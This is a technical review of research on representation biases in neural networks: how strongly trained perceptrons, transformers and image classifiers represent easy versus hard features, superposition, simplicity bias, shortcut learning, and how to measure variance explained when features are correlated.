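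Block structure therefore shows that large networks trained on natural images can have very uneven representations, but not that the unevenness favours easy or common features. The dominant component also lowers the percentage for every feature unrelated to it, which is another reason to compare ratios. Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the layers in a block with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that large variance was a poor guide to what those layers contributed.

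### Width when features outnumber units

Width may have had little effect in the perceptrons because their layers had far more units than they needed to represent two features. In a language model that relies on superposition, width could determine which features the model represents at all.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied this with a toy model that compresses 10,000 features into a layer of $m$ units and then tries to reconstruct them. Each feature is usually zero, and on average $E$ of them are active at a time. Leaving a feature out causes an error that does not depend on the width. Including it causes interference with other features, which decreases as the layer gets wider. In narrow layers, the trained models represented some features with almost equal strength and dropped the rest, even though all the features were equally frequent and equally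 important. Above a critical width, they represented every feature. This width grows roughly as

$$m^*\sim E\log\frac{n}{E}$$

where $n$ is the number of features. With $n=10{,}000$ and $E=50$, the expression gives about 265, up to a constant factor. Even below the critical width, the models always represented more features than they had units.

When features differed in frequency, the models represented the most frequent ones first and needed a wider layer to represent every feature. This fits the finding that common features explain more variance, but the reason is different. A model that drops a feature does not compute it, so it does not meet the condition that the features be computed equally well.

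Above the critical width, where the model represents every feature, Guo and colleagues found that more frequent features occupied more dimensions but had slightly smaller amplitudes. The extra dimensions protect a frequent feature from interference, so it needs less amplitude to stand out. It may still explain more variance because of the factor $p(1-p)$. But if language models behave like this, their common features would shift the activity less than their rare ones, and a large gap in variance would come from frequency alone.

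It is uncertain how far the result extends. The features in the toy model need no computation, and in this experiment the most frequent one was only about six times as common as the rarest. The frequencies of words and their meanings vary far more widely.

### Data quantity and the choice of features

More training data can change which features a network relies on. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as data compression. Describing a dataset with the help of a model takes a fixed number of bits for the model, $K$, plus some extra bits, $D$, for each example that the model predicts imperfectly. With $N$ examples, the total is $K+ND$. A simple feature gives a model with a low $K$, and a more predictive feature gives one with a low $D$. The complex feature becomes the better choice once the number of examples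 exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{K_{\text{complex}}-K_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}}-D_{\text{complex}}}$$

For instance, if the models take 6,000 and 1,000 bits, and need an extra 0.1 and 0.5 bits per example respectively, the switch happens at 12,500 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, training networks to tell whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. In the first version, the digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. In the second, a small watermark was more reliable than shape but harder to learn. They measured how much a network relied on a feature by shuffling that feature across the test images and recording the loss of accuracy. With more training data, networks moved from colour to shape in the first version and from shape to watermark in the second. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation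 of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually while the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues estimated a model's length from how quickly a network learned the feature by itself, so "simple" here means learnable from few examples. The theory therefore uses measurements of each feature learned separately to predict how the features compete.

The formula also helps to explain an older result in which larger networks did not help. Shah and colleagues joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, with both halves predicting the label perfectly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, whatever its size and regularisation. When both features are perfect predictors, the denominator in the formula is zero, and no amount of data makes the complex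 feature worthwhile. The paper also reports that the strongest directions in the trained networks do respond to the photographs, so this is another case in which networks represent a feature without relying on it.

These results are about which features models rely on when several features compete to predict one label. They suggest that models trained on more data compute more of the complex features, but they do not show how strongly the models represent those features.

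### Transformers, perceptrons and training time

More data can also make a hard feature slower to learn. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and perceptrons to find the parity of half the bits in a string, without telling them which half. With 10,000 training steps, the perceptron reliably learned the task on strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples, and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also managed 16 bits with 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more data. When every example was new, it failed on strings longer than 10 bits.

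Paren then doubled the transformer's width, doubled the number of training steps and raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000, all at once. Accuracy fell because the large model saw each example only about 21 times on average, compared with about 320 times for the small model.

The accuracy on the training data confirms that the transformers had not trained for long enough. With 18-bit strings and 80,000 examples, a transformer was right on only 50.6% of its training examples after 10,000 steps, close to guessing. With 100,000 steps, it learned the parity perfectly. Even when Paren kept the number of passes through the data constant, larger datasets slowed learning on the hardest strings. For 22-bit strings, accuracy on the training data was 90% with 24,000 examples but 77% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps.

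This doesn't contradict the compression account, which is about the best solution for a given amount of data, not how long training takes to find it. Paren's transformers often didn't reach that solution.

He also varied how reliably the feature predicted the label. Transformers did better than perceptrons with unreliable features but worse with long strings. In another test, he combined five easy features that each matched the label 60% of the time with one harder parity that always matched it. Both kinds of network had trouble using a parity of 10 or more bits with only 8,000 examples. A constant supply of new examples helped the perceptron, but the transformer often did worse.

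Paren acknowledges that the comparison between the two architectures is loose. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the perceptron. The two also differed in learning rate, and only the transformer used dropout and weight decay. He chose the sizes so that the tasks would be neither trivial nor impossible for either network.

Paren measured accuracy and did not examine the representations, but his results suggest a prediction about them. If transformers take especially long to learn hard features, and features learned late explain less variance, then transformers should have larger gaps than perceptrons on the same parity task. His results also suggest that in large models, as in the four-feature experiments, a hard feature that explains little variance may be one that the model has not finished learning.

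### The sizes of the networks

The perceptron experiments on depth, width and initial weights started from a network with about 55,000 weights. The transformers in the dropout comparison had roughly two million weights, and Paren's largest had about 15 million. Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers were variants of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which have about 25 million and 45 million weights in their standard versions. DINOv3 is larger, but Yang and colleagues measured only its abstraction. The effect of depth on features with equal roles has been measured only in perceptrons, and these are at least ten thousand times smaller than a language model with a billion weights.

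## Experiments with more realistic text and images

The basic experiment differs from real applications in its data as well as its scale, because its inputs are rows of random digits with no word order, grammar or spatial layout. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on letter strings, nested brackets and simple English sentences, and image networks on pictures of coloured objects. These tasks are more natural, but the experimenters still know what the network has to compute. Each feature still has its own output, and nearly all the features are statistically independent.

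### Two places to measure a transformer

These transformers have an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which then gives the answers one at a time. Each part has four layers and represents every token (here a letter, bracket or word) with 128 units. Lampinen and colleagues measured variance explained in the last layer of each part. For the encoder, they joined the activity for all the tokens into one vector. For the decoder, they measured each feature only at the step where the decoder outputs it.

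The encoder and the decoder's last layer both differ from the perceptron's penultimate layer, where two finished features shared the same 64 units. Features in the encoder share one representation, but the decoder has four more layers in which to finish computing them, so a feature that explains little variance in the encoder may not exist there yet. In the decoder's last layer the computation is complete, but each feature has its own step. The features therefore don't share the same variance, and two features could each explain 90% of the variance at their own steps. A low share in the decoder means that most of the activity at that step varies with something other than the answer.

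### Letter strings

The letter task is the closest to the task with binary digits. Each input has 40 letters from A to I, divided into eight blocks of five, with one feature for each block. Four of the features are true if the first one, two, three or four letters of the block match a target such as A, B, C. Three are true if all but one of the first two, three or four letters match, which resembles exclusive or. The last is true if the number of matches among four letters is odd. The remaining letters are noise. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on 128 such datasets, each with the outputs in a different random order.

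The decoder's results resembled the perceptron's, with exact matches explaining the most variance and the odd-number feature the least. In the encoder, no feature explained much of the variance, but simpler features again explained more than complex ones, and features that depended on more letters explained more than those that depended on fewer.

The encoder's pattern could arise without any learning, because of how the researchers generated the data. A random block matches a four-letter target only once in 6,561 times. To make each feature true in half of the inputs, they redrew the relevant letters until they got the desired answer, so a true four-letter match fixes four letters at once. Now imagine an encoder that computes nothing and merely has one unit for each possible letter at each position. If a feature being true raises the chance that a letter matches its target from $q_0$ to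 $q_1$, the feature contributes a variance at that position of

$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac98\,(q_1-q_0)^2$$

The factor $\tfrac14$ is $p(1-p)$ for a feature that is true half the time, and $\tfrac98$ accounts for the eight other letters, which become less likely as the target becomes more likely.

| Feature | Chance of a match at each position, if false | If true | Total variance contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
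| Exact match, one letter | 0% | 100% | 0.28 |
| Exact match, four letters | 11% | 100% | 0.89 |
| All but one of four letters | 11% | 75% | 0.46 |
| Odd number of matches among four | 4% | 26% | 0.05 |

Like the trained encoders, this hypothetical encoder favours simple features over complex ones and four-letter matches over one-letter matches. Measuring an untrained encoder on the same inputs would show how much of the pattern comes from training. The decoder's result is better evidence of a learned bias, because by its last layer the decoder can discard the letters and keep only the answer.

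The transformers also showed a position bias, which the perceptron could not have because it gives all its answers at once. In the decoder, features that came earlier in the output sequence generally explained more variance, while position made little difference in the encoder. The features were ordered randomly, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the bias. One possible reason is that a decoder receives its earlier answers as input, so later steps carry more activity unrelated to the current answer.

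Lampinen and colleagues then repeated the test of learning order by adding the letter features to the training one at a time. Features trained first had an advantage in the encoder, and the ranking of features there hardly changed once the network had learned the first few. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the encoder's representation was by then good enough for the remaining features, so later training did not need to change it much. The decoder was less stable, and each new feature disturbed the ones already learned more than the previous addition had. At the decoder's last layer, the effect of learning order seemed weaker than in the perceptron.

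One observation from the perceptron did recur. The variance explained by a feature kept growing in steps as the network learned other features, even after it had mastered that one. This growth may have an additional cause in a transformer. Because the same weights process every position, training on one feature can strengthen the activity for another. The variance explained by a feature tended to rise even before training on that feature began.

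### Nested brackets

Letter blocks have no structure beyond their order, so Lampinen and colleagues also used strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket, up to ten levels of nesting and at most 64 tokens. The transformers output five features of each string: the type of the first bracket, the type of the first bracket at the deepest level, the maximum depth, the number of outermost pairs, and the largest number of pairs directly inside any one pair (or the number of outermost pairs, if that is larger). In the string `([]{})[]`, for example, the first bracket is round, the first at the deepest level is square, and the three numbers are all 2.

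In the decoder, the type of the first bracket explained much more variance than any feature that involves structure. The most informative comparison is with the type of the first bracket at the deepest level, because both features are the type of a single bracket, but only the second requires the network to work out the nesting.

The encoder showed nearly the opposite pattern, with maximum depth explaining the most variance. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that early transformer layers represent depth strongly in such strings.

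The bracket task is less controlled than the letter task. String length correlates with some features, such as the number of outermost pairs, so Lampinen and colleagues adjusted for length. Leaving out the adjustment changed the numbers but not the broad pattern. The transformers also did not learn every feature perfectly, so the structural features may have explained little variance in the decoder because the networks computed them poorly. Across 32 training runs, higher accuracy on a feature did not clearly go with more variance explained. However, accuracy varied little between runs, so this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. It also compares runs on the same feature, while the concern is about differences between features.

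### English sentences

For their most natural text, Lampinen and colleagues generated English sentences from a small grammar with two structures. In the sequential structure, one clause follows the other ("the child heard that the owls ran"), and in the nested structure, one clause interrupts the other ("the owls that the child heard ran"). The grammar sometimes adds adjectives and location phrases, which can contain further nouns that the network has to ignore. The transformers predicted the structure, the tense, whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative, which noun played each of the two roles, and whether each of those nouns was singular or plural.

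In the decoder, the identities of the two nouns explained far more variance than any other feature. Whether the nouns were singular or plural explained much less. A preference for simple features doesn't account for this difference, because the network has to parse the sentence in the same way to report either feature. Lampinen and colleagues attribute it to the number of possible answers, which is two for singular or plural but larger for a noun's identity. Similarly, the sentence's tone (positive, neutral or negative) explained more variance than its tense (present or past).

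They consider this reasonable in retrospect, since each possible answer has its own output score. It also means that the features do not have quite the same role, because a feature with ten answers controls ten scores and a feature with two answers controls two. Part of the effect follows from the definition of variance. Suppose a feature has $K$ equally common values, and the activity for any two of them lies the same distance $d$ apart. The feature then contributes a variance of

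$$\frac{d^2}{2}\left(1-\frac1K\right)$$

The variance is $0.25d^2$ for two values, $0.33d^2$ for three and $0.45d^2$ for ten. It never exceeds $0.5d^2$, so adding values beyond two can at most double the variance if the distances stay the same. In a model with tens of thousands of possible outputs, this part of the effect would be hardly larger than in one with ten. A larger increase would also require the answers to be further apart.

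In the encoder, sentence structure explained the most variance, although it has only two values. Like depth in the bracket strings, structure is tied to the words at many positions. The two example sentences contain the same words, but most of them are in different places, so an encoder that only encoded which word was where would already give structure a large share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the encoder's residual connections to the input favour features spread over a large part of it. Either way, structure's large share of the variance is weak evidence for a reversed bias, because the encoder's activity may reflect the raw input as much as the computed features.

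### Colour, texture and shape

The image experiments produced a reversal that is harder to dismiss. Each picture showed a single object with one of ten colours, one of ten textures and one of ten shapes, and the network output all three. Lampinen and colleagues compared ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer ResNet, with a plain convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole image and repeatedly pools the results over neighbouring positions. Both ended with a pooling layer that summarises the whole image, followed by a small classifier with one hidden layer. The researchers measured the representations at this final pooling layer and at the classifier's hidden layer, the penultimate layer of the network.

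Colour should be the easiest feature, since a network can detect it from a single pixel of the object. Both the plain network and ResNet-18 learned colour first and shape last. The plain network represented colour most strongly, as expected from the perceptron results, but ResNet-18 was strongly biased towards shape. In both networks the bias was largest at the pooling layer and smaller at the penultimate layer.

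The learning curves show that colour briefly explained the most variance early in the ResNet's training, but shape quickly overtook it. In the perceptron, by contrast, the variance explained by the easy feature kept growing while the network learned the hard one. An early lead is therefore not always self-reinforcing. The number of possible answers cannot explain the ResNet's preference either, because all three features have ten each.

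Shape is not the hardest visual feature by every measure. Hermann and Lampinen probed untrained networks, including a ResNet-50, and found that colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They used more complex shapes and textures and rotated both, so the ranking of shape and texture may depend on the images or on the measure of difficulty. Colour was easiest in both studies, so the ResNet's bias toward shape over colour is still a bias toward the harder feature.

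Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from the combination of residual connections and the need to use information from a large area to recognise a shape. Residual connections alone did not change the bias in their perceptrons, but this does not contradict the suggestion, because a row of digits has no spatial layout. Depth could also explain the reversal, since ResNet-18 has many more layers than the plain network and its later units can combine information from a larger part of the image. Removing the residual connections from ResNet-18 while keeping its depth would help to distinguish the two explanations. One could also compare how many units encode shape in each version, which *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimated for various convolutional networks.

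### Distractor objects and binary labels

The ResNet's bias toward shape did not carry over to a second task, described below, in which each image contained three objects and all the labels were binary. In that task, ResNet-18 represented colour and texture more strongly than shape, as the plain network did. Two follow-up experiments introduced the changes to the task in stages.

| Objects in the image | Labels for colour, texture and shape | What ResNet-18 had to report | What it represented most strongly |
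|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ten-way | The object's features | Shape |
| One | Binary | The object's features | Shape, but less strongly |
| Three | Binary | One object's features | Colour and texture |
| Three | Binary | One object's features and relations between the other two | Colour and texture |

The direction of the bias reversed when Lampinen and colleagues added two distractor objects, which the network only had to ignore. They conclude that both the distractors and the change in labels may contribute to the reversal, with the distractors contributing more. They did not test three objects with ten-way labels, so it is unclear whether the distractors alone would have been enough.

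The weaker bias with binary labels could partly result from how the bias was measured. Each binary label divided the colours, textures or shapes arbitrarily into two groups. If the network still represented all ten colours, each equally distant from every other, a regression on a label that separates five colours from the other five would explain only a ninth of the variance due to colour. The same loss for texture and shape would lower all the percentages and shrink the differences between them, even if the ratios stayed the same.

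The effect of the distractors is harder to dismiss in this way, because adding them changed which feature dominated. Photographs usually contain several objects and a background. If the ResNet's preference for shape depends on seeing one object at a time, it may not carry over to networks trained on photographs. But the pictures with distractors are still far simpler than photographs, so they do not establish that colour and texture would dominate in those networks.

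### Relations between objects

The three-object images were designed to include features that are harder to compute than colour, texture or shape. The network output these basic features for one object, and whether the other two objects matched in colour, in texture and in shape. These relational features resemble the exclusive or (XOR), because knowing the colour of one object does not help to predict whether the other one matches. All the labels were binary, so neither basic nor relational features had an advantage from the number of possible answers.

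At the pooling layer, basic features explained more variance than relational ones in both the plain network and ResNet-18, even though the two architectures had given different results for colour and shape in the single-object pictures. Lampinen and colleagues describe the advantage of basic over relational features as comparatively consistent. In the decoder results for brackets, the first bracket's type also had an advantage over features that depend on how the brackets relate to one another.

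This finding is limited, however, because all the biases in the three-object task were very weak by the penultimate layer, where the computation is complete. Relational features could be weak at the earlier pooling layer partly because the network has not finished computing them, just as some features may not yet exist in the encoder. The classifier's hidden layer comes after the pooling layer and can still compute a nonlinear comparison between two objects. The perceptron's large gap, in contrast, was measured at the penultimate layer.

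Lampinen and colleagues (2025) regard representation biases as a fairly general phenomenon of feature learning, occurring in transformers and convolutional networks as well as in perceptrons. The text and image experiments support the existence of these biases, but give much less support to a bias that always favours the same feature. Changing the architecture switched the favoured feature from colour to shape, and changing the pictures switched it back. Predicting whether colour or shape will dominate in a particular large classifier therefore requires knowing much more than which one is easier. The prediction that simple properties will outweigh relations has better support, although the evidence about the size of the effect is mixed.

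### What these tasks still lack

Even in the most natural of these tasks, the features in the sentences and pictures are independent and their values are equally common, unlike those of real words and objects. The networks also output only a few features, at most eight.

The transformers also differed from language models in their training task, which was to answer a fixed list of questions about a complete input. A language model predicts the next word, and its features do not all serve the same output. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) studies features that transformers compute even though they appear redundant for predicting the immediate next token. It introduces a way to estimate how different parts of the training signal, including a feature's influence on later tokens, cause such features to develop.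 If one feature helps predict the next word and another helps only with much later words, a difference in variance between them may reflect their different roles.

Experiments can move closer to next-word prediction while remaining controlled. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) uses three toy languages of increasing complexity, in which different contexts share hidden semantic features. It tracks the geometry of the representations across network depth, width and training time. But the models make only one prediction per sequence, instead of predicting every word in turn.

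In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict every next token in sequences generated by five hidden processes. Each token combined the current symbols of all five processes into one of 432 arbitrary numbers, and nothing in the data marked the processes as separate. Tracking each process separately takes ten dimensions, two for each, while tracking every combination of their states takes 242.

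When the processes were independent, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained transformers, and the main directions for different processes were nearly perpendicular. Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately lost useful information. The transformers still came to use about ten dimensions early in training, and those trained with more noise expanded to more dimensions later.

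This result suggests that independent features can remain separate under next-token prediction, so it is meaningful to ask how much variance each one explains. Shai and colleagues did not compare processes that are easy to track with ones that are hard to track. Their setup could be adapted to do this, but each process would have to be equally useful for prediction.

These tasks also involve much less context than ordinary language use, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. The answer about a letter block depends only on that block, and the meaning of the question never changes. In a conversation, earlier text can change how a model represents the same statement. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that the direction separating factual from non-factual answers can reverse for questions related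 to the conversation. A feature's share of the variance might therefore also depend on when in a conversation researchers measure it.

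## Experiments with correlated and competing features

Features in natural data rarely vary independently. Most bananas are yellow, and texts that mention December often mention Christmas. Lampinen and colleagues kept such correlations out of nearly all their datasets so that each feature would contribute to exactly one output. If colour predicted shape, a network could use colour to help identify shape, and the two features would no longer play the same role. Independence also ensures that the same variance is not counted towards more than one feature.

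Lampinen and colleagues left "entangled features" for future work. "Entangled" can mean that features correlate in the data or that they share directions in the representation. Correlated features may also compete to predict the same label.

### Variance that two features share

Without its noise, the earlier worked example has activity $\phi=3f_1u+f_2v$ and total variance 10. Each feature is still $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, but the two now have a correlation of 0.6, so their values match in 80% of inputs.

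A regression on $f_1$ alone recovers $3u+0.6v$, because $f_1$ partly predicts $f_2$. It explains $(9+0.36)/10=93.6\%$ of the variance. A regression on $f_2$ alone recovers $1.8u+v$ and explains $(3.24+1)/10=42.4\%$. The two figures add up to 136% because both include the same 36 percentage points.

A feature's unique share is how much less variance a regression on all the features explains when that feature is removed. Here the two features together explain all the variance, so the unique share is $100-42.4=57.6\%$ for $f_1$ and $100-93.6=6.4\%$ for $f_2$.

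| Measure | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone, independent features | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Each feature alone, correlation 0.6 | 93.6% | 42.4% | 2.2 |
| Unique share, correlation 0.6 | 57.6% | 6.4% | 9 |

A study that compares how strongly a layer represents two correlated features should report their unique shares of the variance. The ratio of these shares is nine to one, which matches the squares of the amplitudes, 3 and 1, whereas separate regressions give a ratio about a quarter as large. Separate regressions can also attribute variance to a feature that the layer does not represent. If the activity were only $3f_1u$, $f_2$ alone would still explain 36% of the variance, but its unique share would be zero.

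The study should also report the correlation and the variance that the features explain together. Unique shares leave out the 36% that can't be attributed to either feature alone, and both shares approach zero as the correlation approaches 1. Unique shares are also harder to compare with three or more features. For features with a variance of 1, the unique variance is $\lVert w_i\rVert^2(1-r_i^2)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's vector in the joint regression and $r_i^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the other features predict. A feature that the others predict well therefore has a small unique share even if its vector is long, so vector lengths are worth reporting too.

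A simpler option for researchers who can generate their own inputs is to test the trained network on data where the features are independent. In the example, this would again give 90% and 10%. With photographs, this test requires enough images of unusual combinations, such as blue bananas, and the network may respond to those in unusual ways.

### Two features that predict one label

If two features predict the same label, a network may be able to predict it from only one of them. Hermann and Lampinen studied this with images of single objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the objects by one feature, and controlled how often a second feature matched it. At a rate of 50%, for example, half of the triangles might be red while the rest had other colours. They then fitted linear probes on images with uncorrelated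 features, so that a probe could not identify shape from colour.

When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, probes could read colour almost perfectly from AlexNet but shape much less well. In two of the three layers tested, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, probes could read shape better than texture. In both cases, the feature that probes read better after training was also the easier one to read from untrained networks.

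In other datasets, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second only correlated with it. Probes usually decoded the second feature less accurately after training than before. The size of this drop hardly depended on the strength of the correlation until the features matched in 90% of images, when accuracy rose slightly instead. Correlation with a useful feature was therefore not enough to strengthen a feature's representation.

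Hermann and Lampinen found a more extreme case, in which an easy feature suppressed a harder but more predictive one. The inputs were rows of 32 binary digits. The hard feature, an exclusive or, matched the label in 90% of examples, and they varied how often an easy, linear feature matched the label. When the easy feature did so in only 80% of examples, a perceptron already relied on it more than on the hard one. The hard feature also became difficult to decode, and probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones.

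The training set had only 256 examples, which may have favoured the easy feature. In Marty and colleagues' compression account, replacing a feature that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time saves about 0.25 bits per example, or 65 bits in total. If the hard feature takes more than 65 extra bits to describe, the easy one is the better choice for this dataset, but the hard one could be better for a larger dataset.

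Competition also affects how a feature's representation changes during training. In one set of runs, where the easy feature matched the label 65% of the time, probes decoded it best early in training and less well as the network learned the hard feature. In the basic experiment, where each feature had its own output, the easy feature's variance grew while the network learned the hard one. Decoding accuracy and variance are different measures, but the contrast makes sense because a network must retain any feature it has to output. An ImageNet classifier does not have to output colour or shape, so its features may compete more than those in the basic experiment.

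### Predictivity and availability

The hard and easy features in these experiments differed both in how well they predicted the label and in how easily a network could extract them. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) called these properties predictivity and availability, and built datasets that let them vary each separately.

Each example has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ and $z_c$. These come from normal distributions with variance 1 and means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$, so the sign of each number is a guess at the label. A $\mu$ of 1.28 makes the guess right 90% of the time, and 1.04 makes it right 85% of the time. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

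$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length one. The amplification factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ control availability. The "shortcut" feature, $z_s$, is more available than the "core" feature, $z_c$, but never more predictive.

Because the features correlate, even the best possible classifier may make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined

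$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance of the network}-\text{reliance of the optimal classifier}$$

Reliance ranges from $-1$, when the answers follow only the core feature, to $+1$, when they follow only the shortcut. It was measured on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers, and in many of these combinations the two numbers pointed to opposite labels.

When both features were 90% predictive, eight-layer perceptrons preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive, and one example network had a bias of 0.53. The bias increased with depth and was relatively small in networks without nonlinear functions. In another version, Hermann and colleagues gave the features equal amplitude but passed the core feature through extra random layers before adding it to the input. The networks again favoured the feature that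 was easier to recover. This version is closer to the contrast between copying and parity, because the features differ in the computation they need.

The effect of depth may depend on whether features compete. Adding layers reduced the advantage of a feature that was stronger in the input in the balanced linear networks described earlier, where each feature had its own output. It increased that advantage in these nonlinear networks, where both features predicted the same label.

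Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. Under several approximations, a network with rectifier units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha\mu$, while a linear network is equally sensitive to both. By this rule, the rectifier network becomes more sensitive to a shortcut that is 85% predictive than to a core feature that is 90% predictive once the shortcut's amplification is 1.24 times as large ($1.28/1.04$). A shortcut that is only 60% predictive would need about five times the core feature's amplification.

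One of the approximations is that examples vary little around the average of their class. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object that natural data vary widely and show that this can matter even in a linear network. In their model, the inputs form clusters, and the network fits the labels by least squares. If the clusters' averages are perpendicular and have length one, the network gives the direction of a cluster a weight of size

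$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. With $\sigma^2=0.5$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The two theories are compatible, because Hermann and colleagues varied a feature's amplitude while Lim and colleagues varied its frequency. The second theory also suggests how common features could gain an advantage beyond the factor $p(1-p)$, although its weights describe the network's output and not its internal activity.

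### Birds, backgrounds and faces

In an image, a feature that covers more pixels should be more available. Hermann and colleagues tested this by drawing a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. ResNet-18 favoured the larger object. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle even if it was less predictive.

They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of land or water. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 became much less accurate on images where the bird and background predicted different labels, while an optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. They found a similar effect in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where smiling influenced whether networks labelled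 a face "attractive".

These results alone do not establish that backgrounds are more available, because the only evidence for availability is the reliance that availability is meant to explain. Changing the images directly gives better evidence. Networks relied more on the bird when Hermann and colleagues enlarged it, removed patches of background or turned the background grey. Changes to the background also had an effect when the researchers trained only a new output layer on a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

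Lim and colleagues measured availability without manipulating the images, by calculating how closely a set of labels aligns with the directions that a network learns fastest. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels scored higher than the correct labels on Waterbirds and CelebA. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which makes the high scores less surprising.

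A network that relies on the background to classify birds may still represent the bird well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which every bird had the matching background. The network's accuracy was only 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy on the worse of the two bird types was 94%, close to the 95.5% achieved by a network trained on birds without backgrounds.

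ImageNet training may have already taught this network about birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining. They trained ResNet-20 on images with a simple top half and a harder bottom half. When both halves predicted the label perfectly, the network failed completely on images whose halves disagreed. A linear probe could still decode the harder half well in two of the three datasets. It did worse on the third, which paired handwritten digits with photographs of cars and trucks and had the largest difference in difficulty. With correlations of 95% or 99%, the probe did well on all three.

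*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* also found that retraining the last layer had limited success when a digit was perfectly correlated with the photograph's class. Accuracy rose from 49% to 68%, compared with a baseline of 88%. The network still distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time, so it seems to have lost the finer distinctions but not all information about the photograph. *Freeze then Train* (2022) derives a more general condition from theory. Standard training learns the core feature only if that feature leaves much less of the label unexplained than the competing feature does.

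Kirichenko and colleagues accept that networks can suppress features, as Hermann and Lampinen found, but argue that networks often learn the neglected feature well and merely give it too little weight in the last layer. Their probe results do not show how strongly the networks represent the feature, since a probe can decode a feature perfectly even when its amplitude is small. It is also hard to tell whether low amplitude or low weight causes the neglect, because a feature's effect on the output is the product of the two.

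Lampinen and colleagues tested whether unequal representation of two features can lead a classifier to rely on them unequally. They took perceptrons that already computed an easy and a hard feature and trained new classifiers on their representations. The new label matched both features equally often. The classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature when both were highly predictive, and equally on the two when both were weakly predictive. A representation bias can therefore affect later systems that use the same representations. Measuring the unique variance of bird and background in networks trained on Waterbirds would help show whether the same happens there.

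The competing features may also occupy different units. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that when the last layer of image networks was retrained separately for each feature, very few units had large weights both times. In the basic experiment, by contrast, units that carried parity usually carried even more variance from the easy feature. The results may be compatible, because a classifier can give little weight to a unit that carries a feature if other units carry that feature more clearly.

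### Superposition with correlated features

Correlated features can share directions in superposition as well as compete for a label. Toy models of superposition, such as the one studied by Guo and colleagues, mostly use independent features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced these with words from real text.

Each of their samples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia and records which of 10,000 frequent words occur there, leaving out words such as "the". The features are thus known exactly and have natural frequencies and correlations. They require no computation, however, so the experiment can reveal effects of frequency and correlation but not of difficulty. An autoencoder compresses the list of words, $f$, into $m$ numbers and then reconstructs it. If $w_i$ is the direction for word $i$, the reconstruction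 is

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle f_j+b_i\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is interference from other words. If the words were independent, interference would be noise, and the network would have to keep the directions apart or use a negative $b_i$ to filter the noise out.

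Interference can help when words are correlated. The direction for "December" partly overlaps with the direction for "Christmas", so when "December" is present, the reconstructed value for "Christmas" rises, which is often correct. If a passage contains all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, which prevents a false positive for "Christmas".

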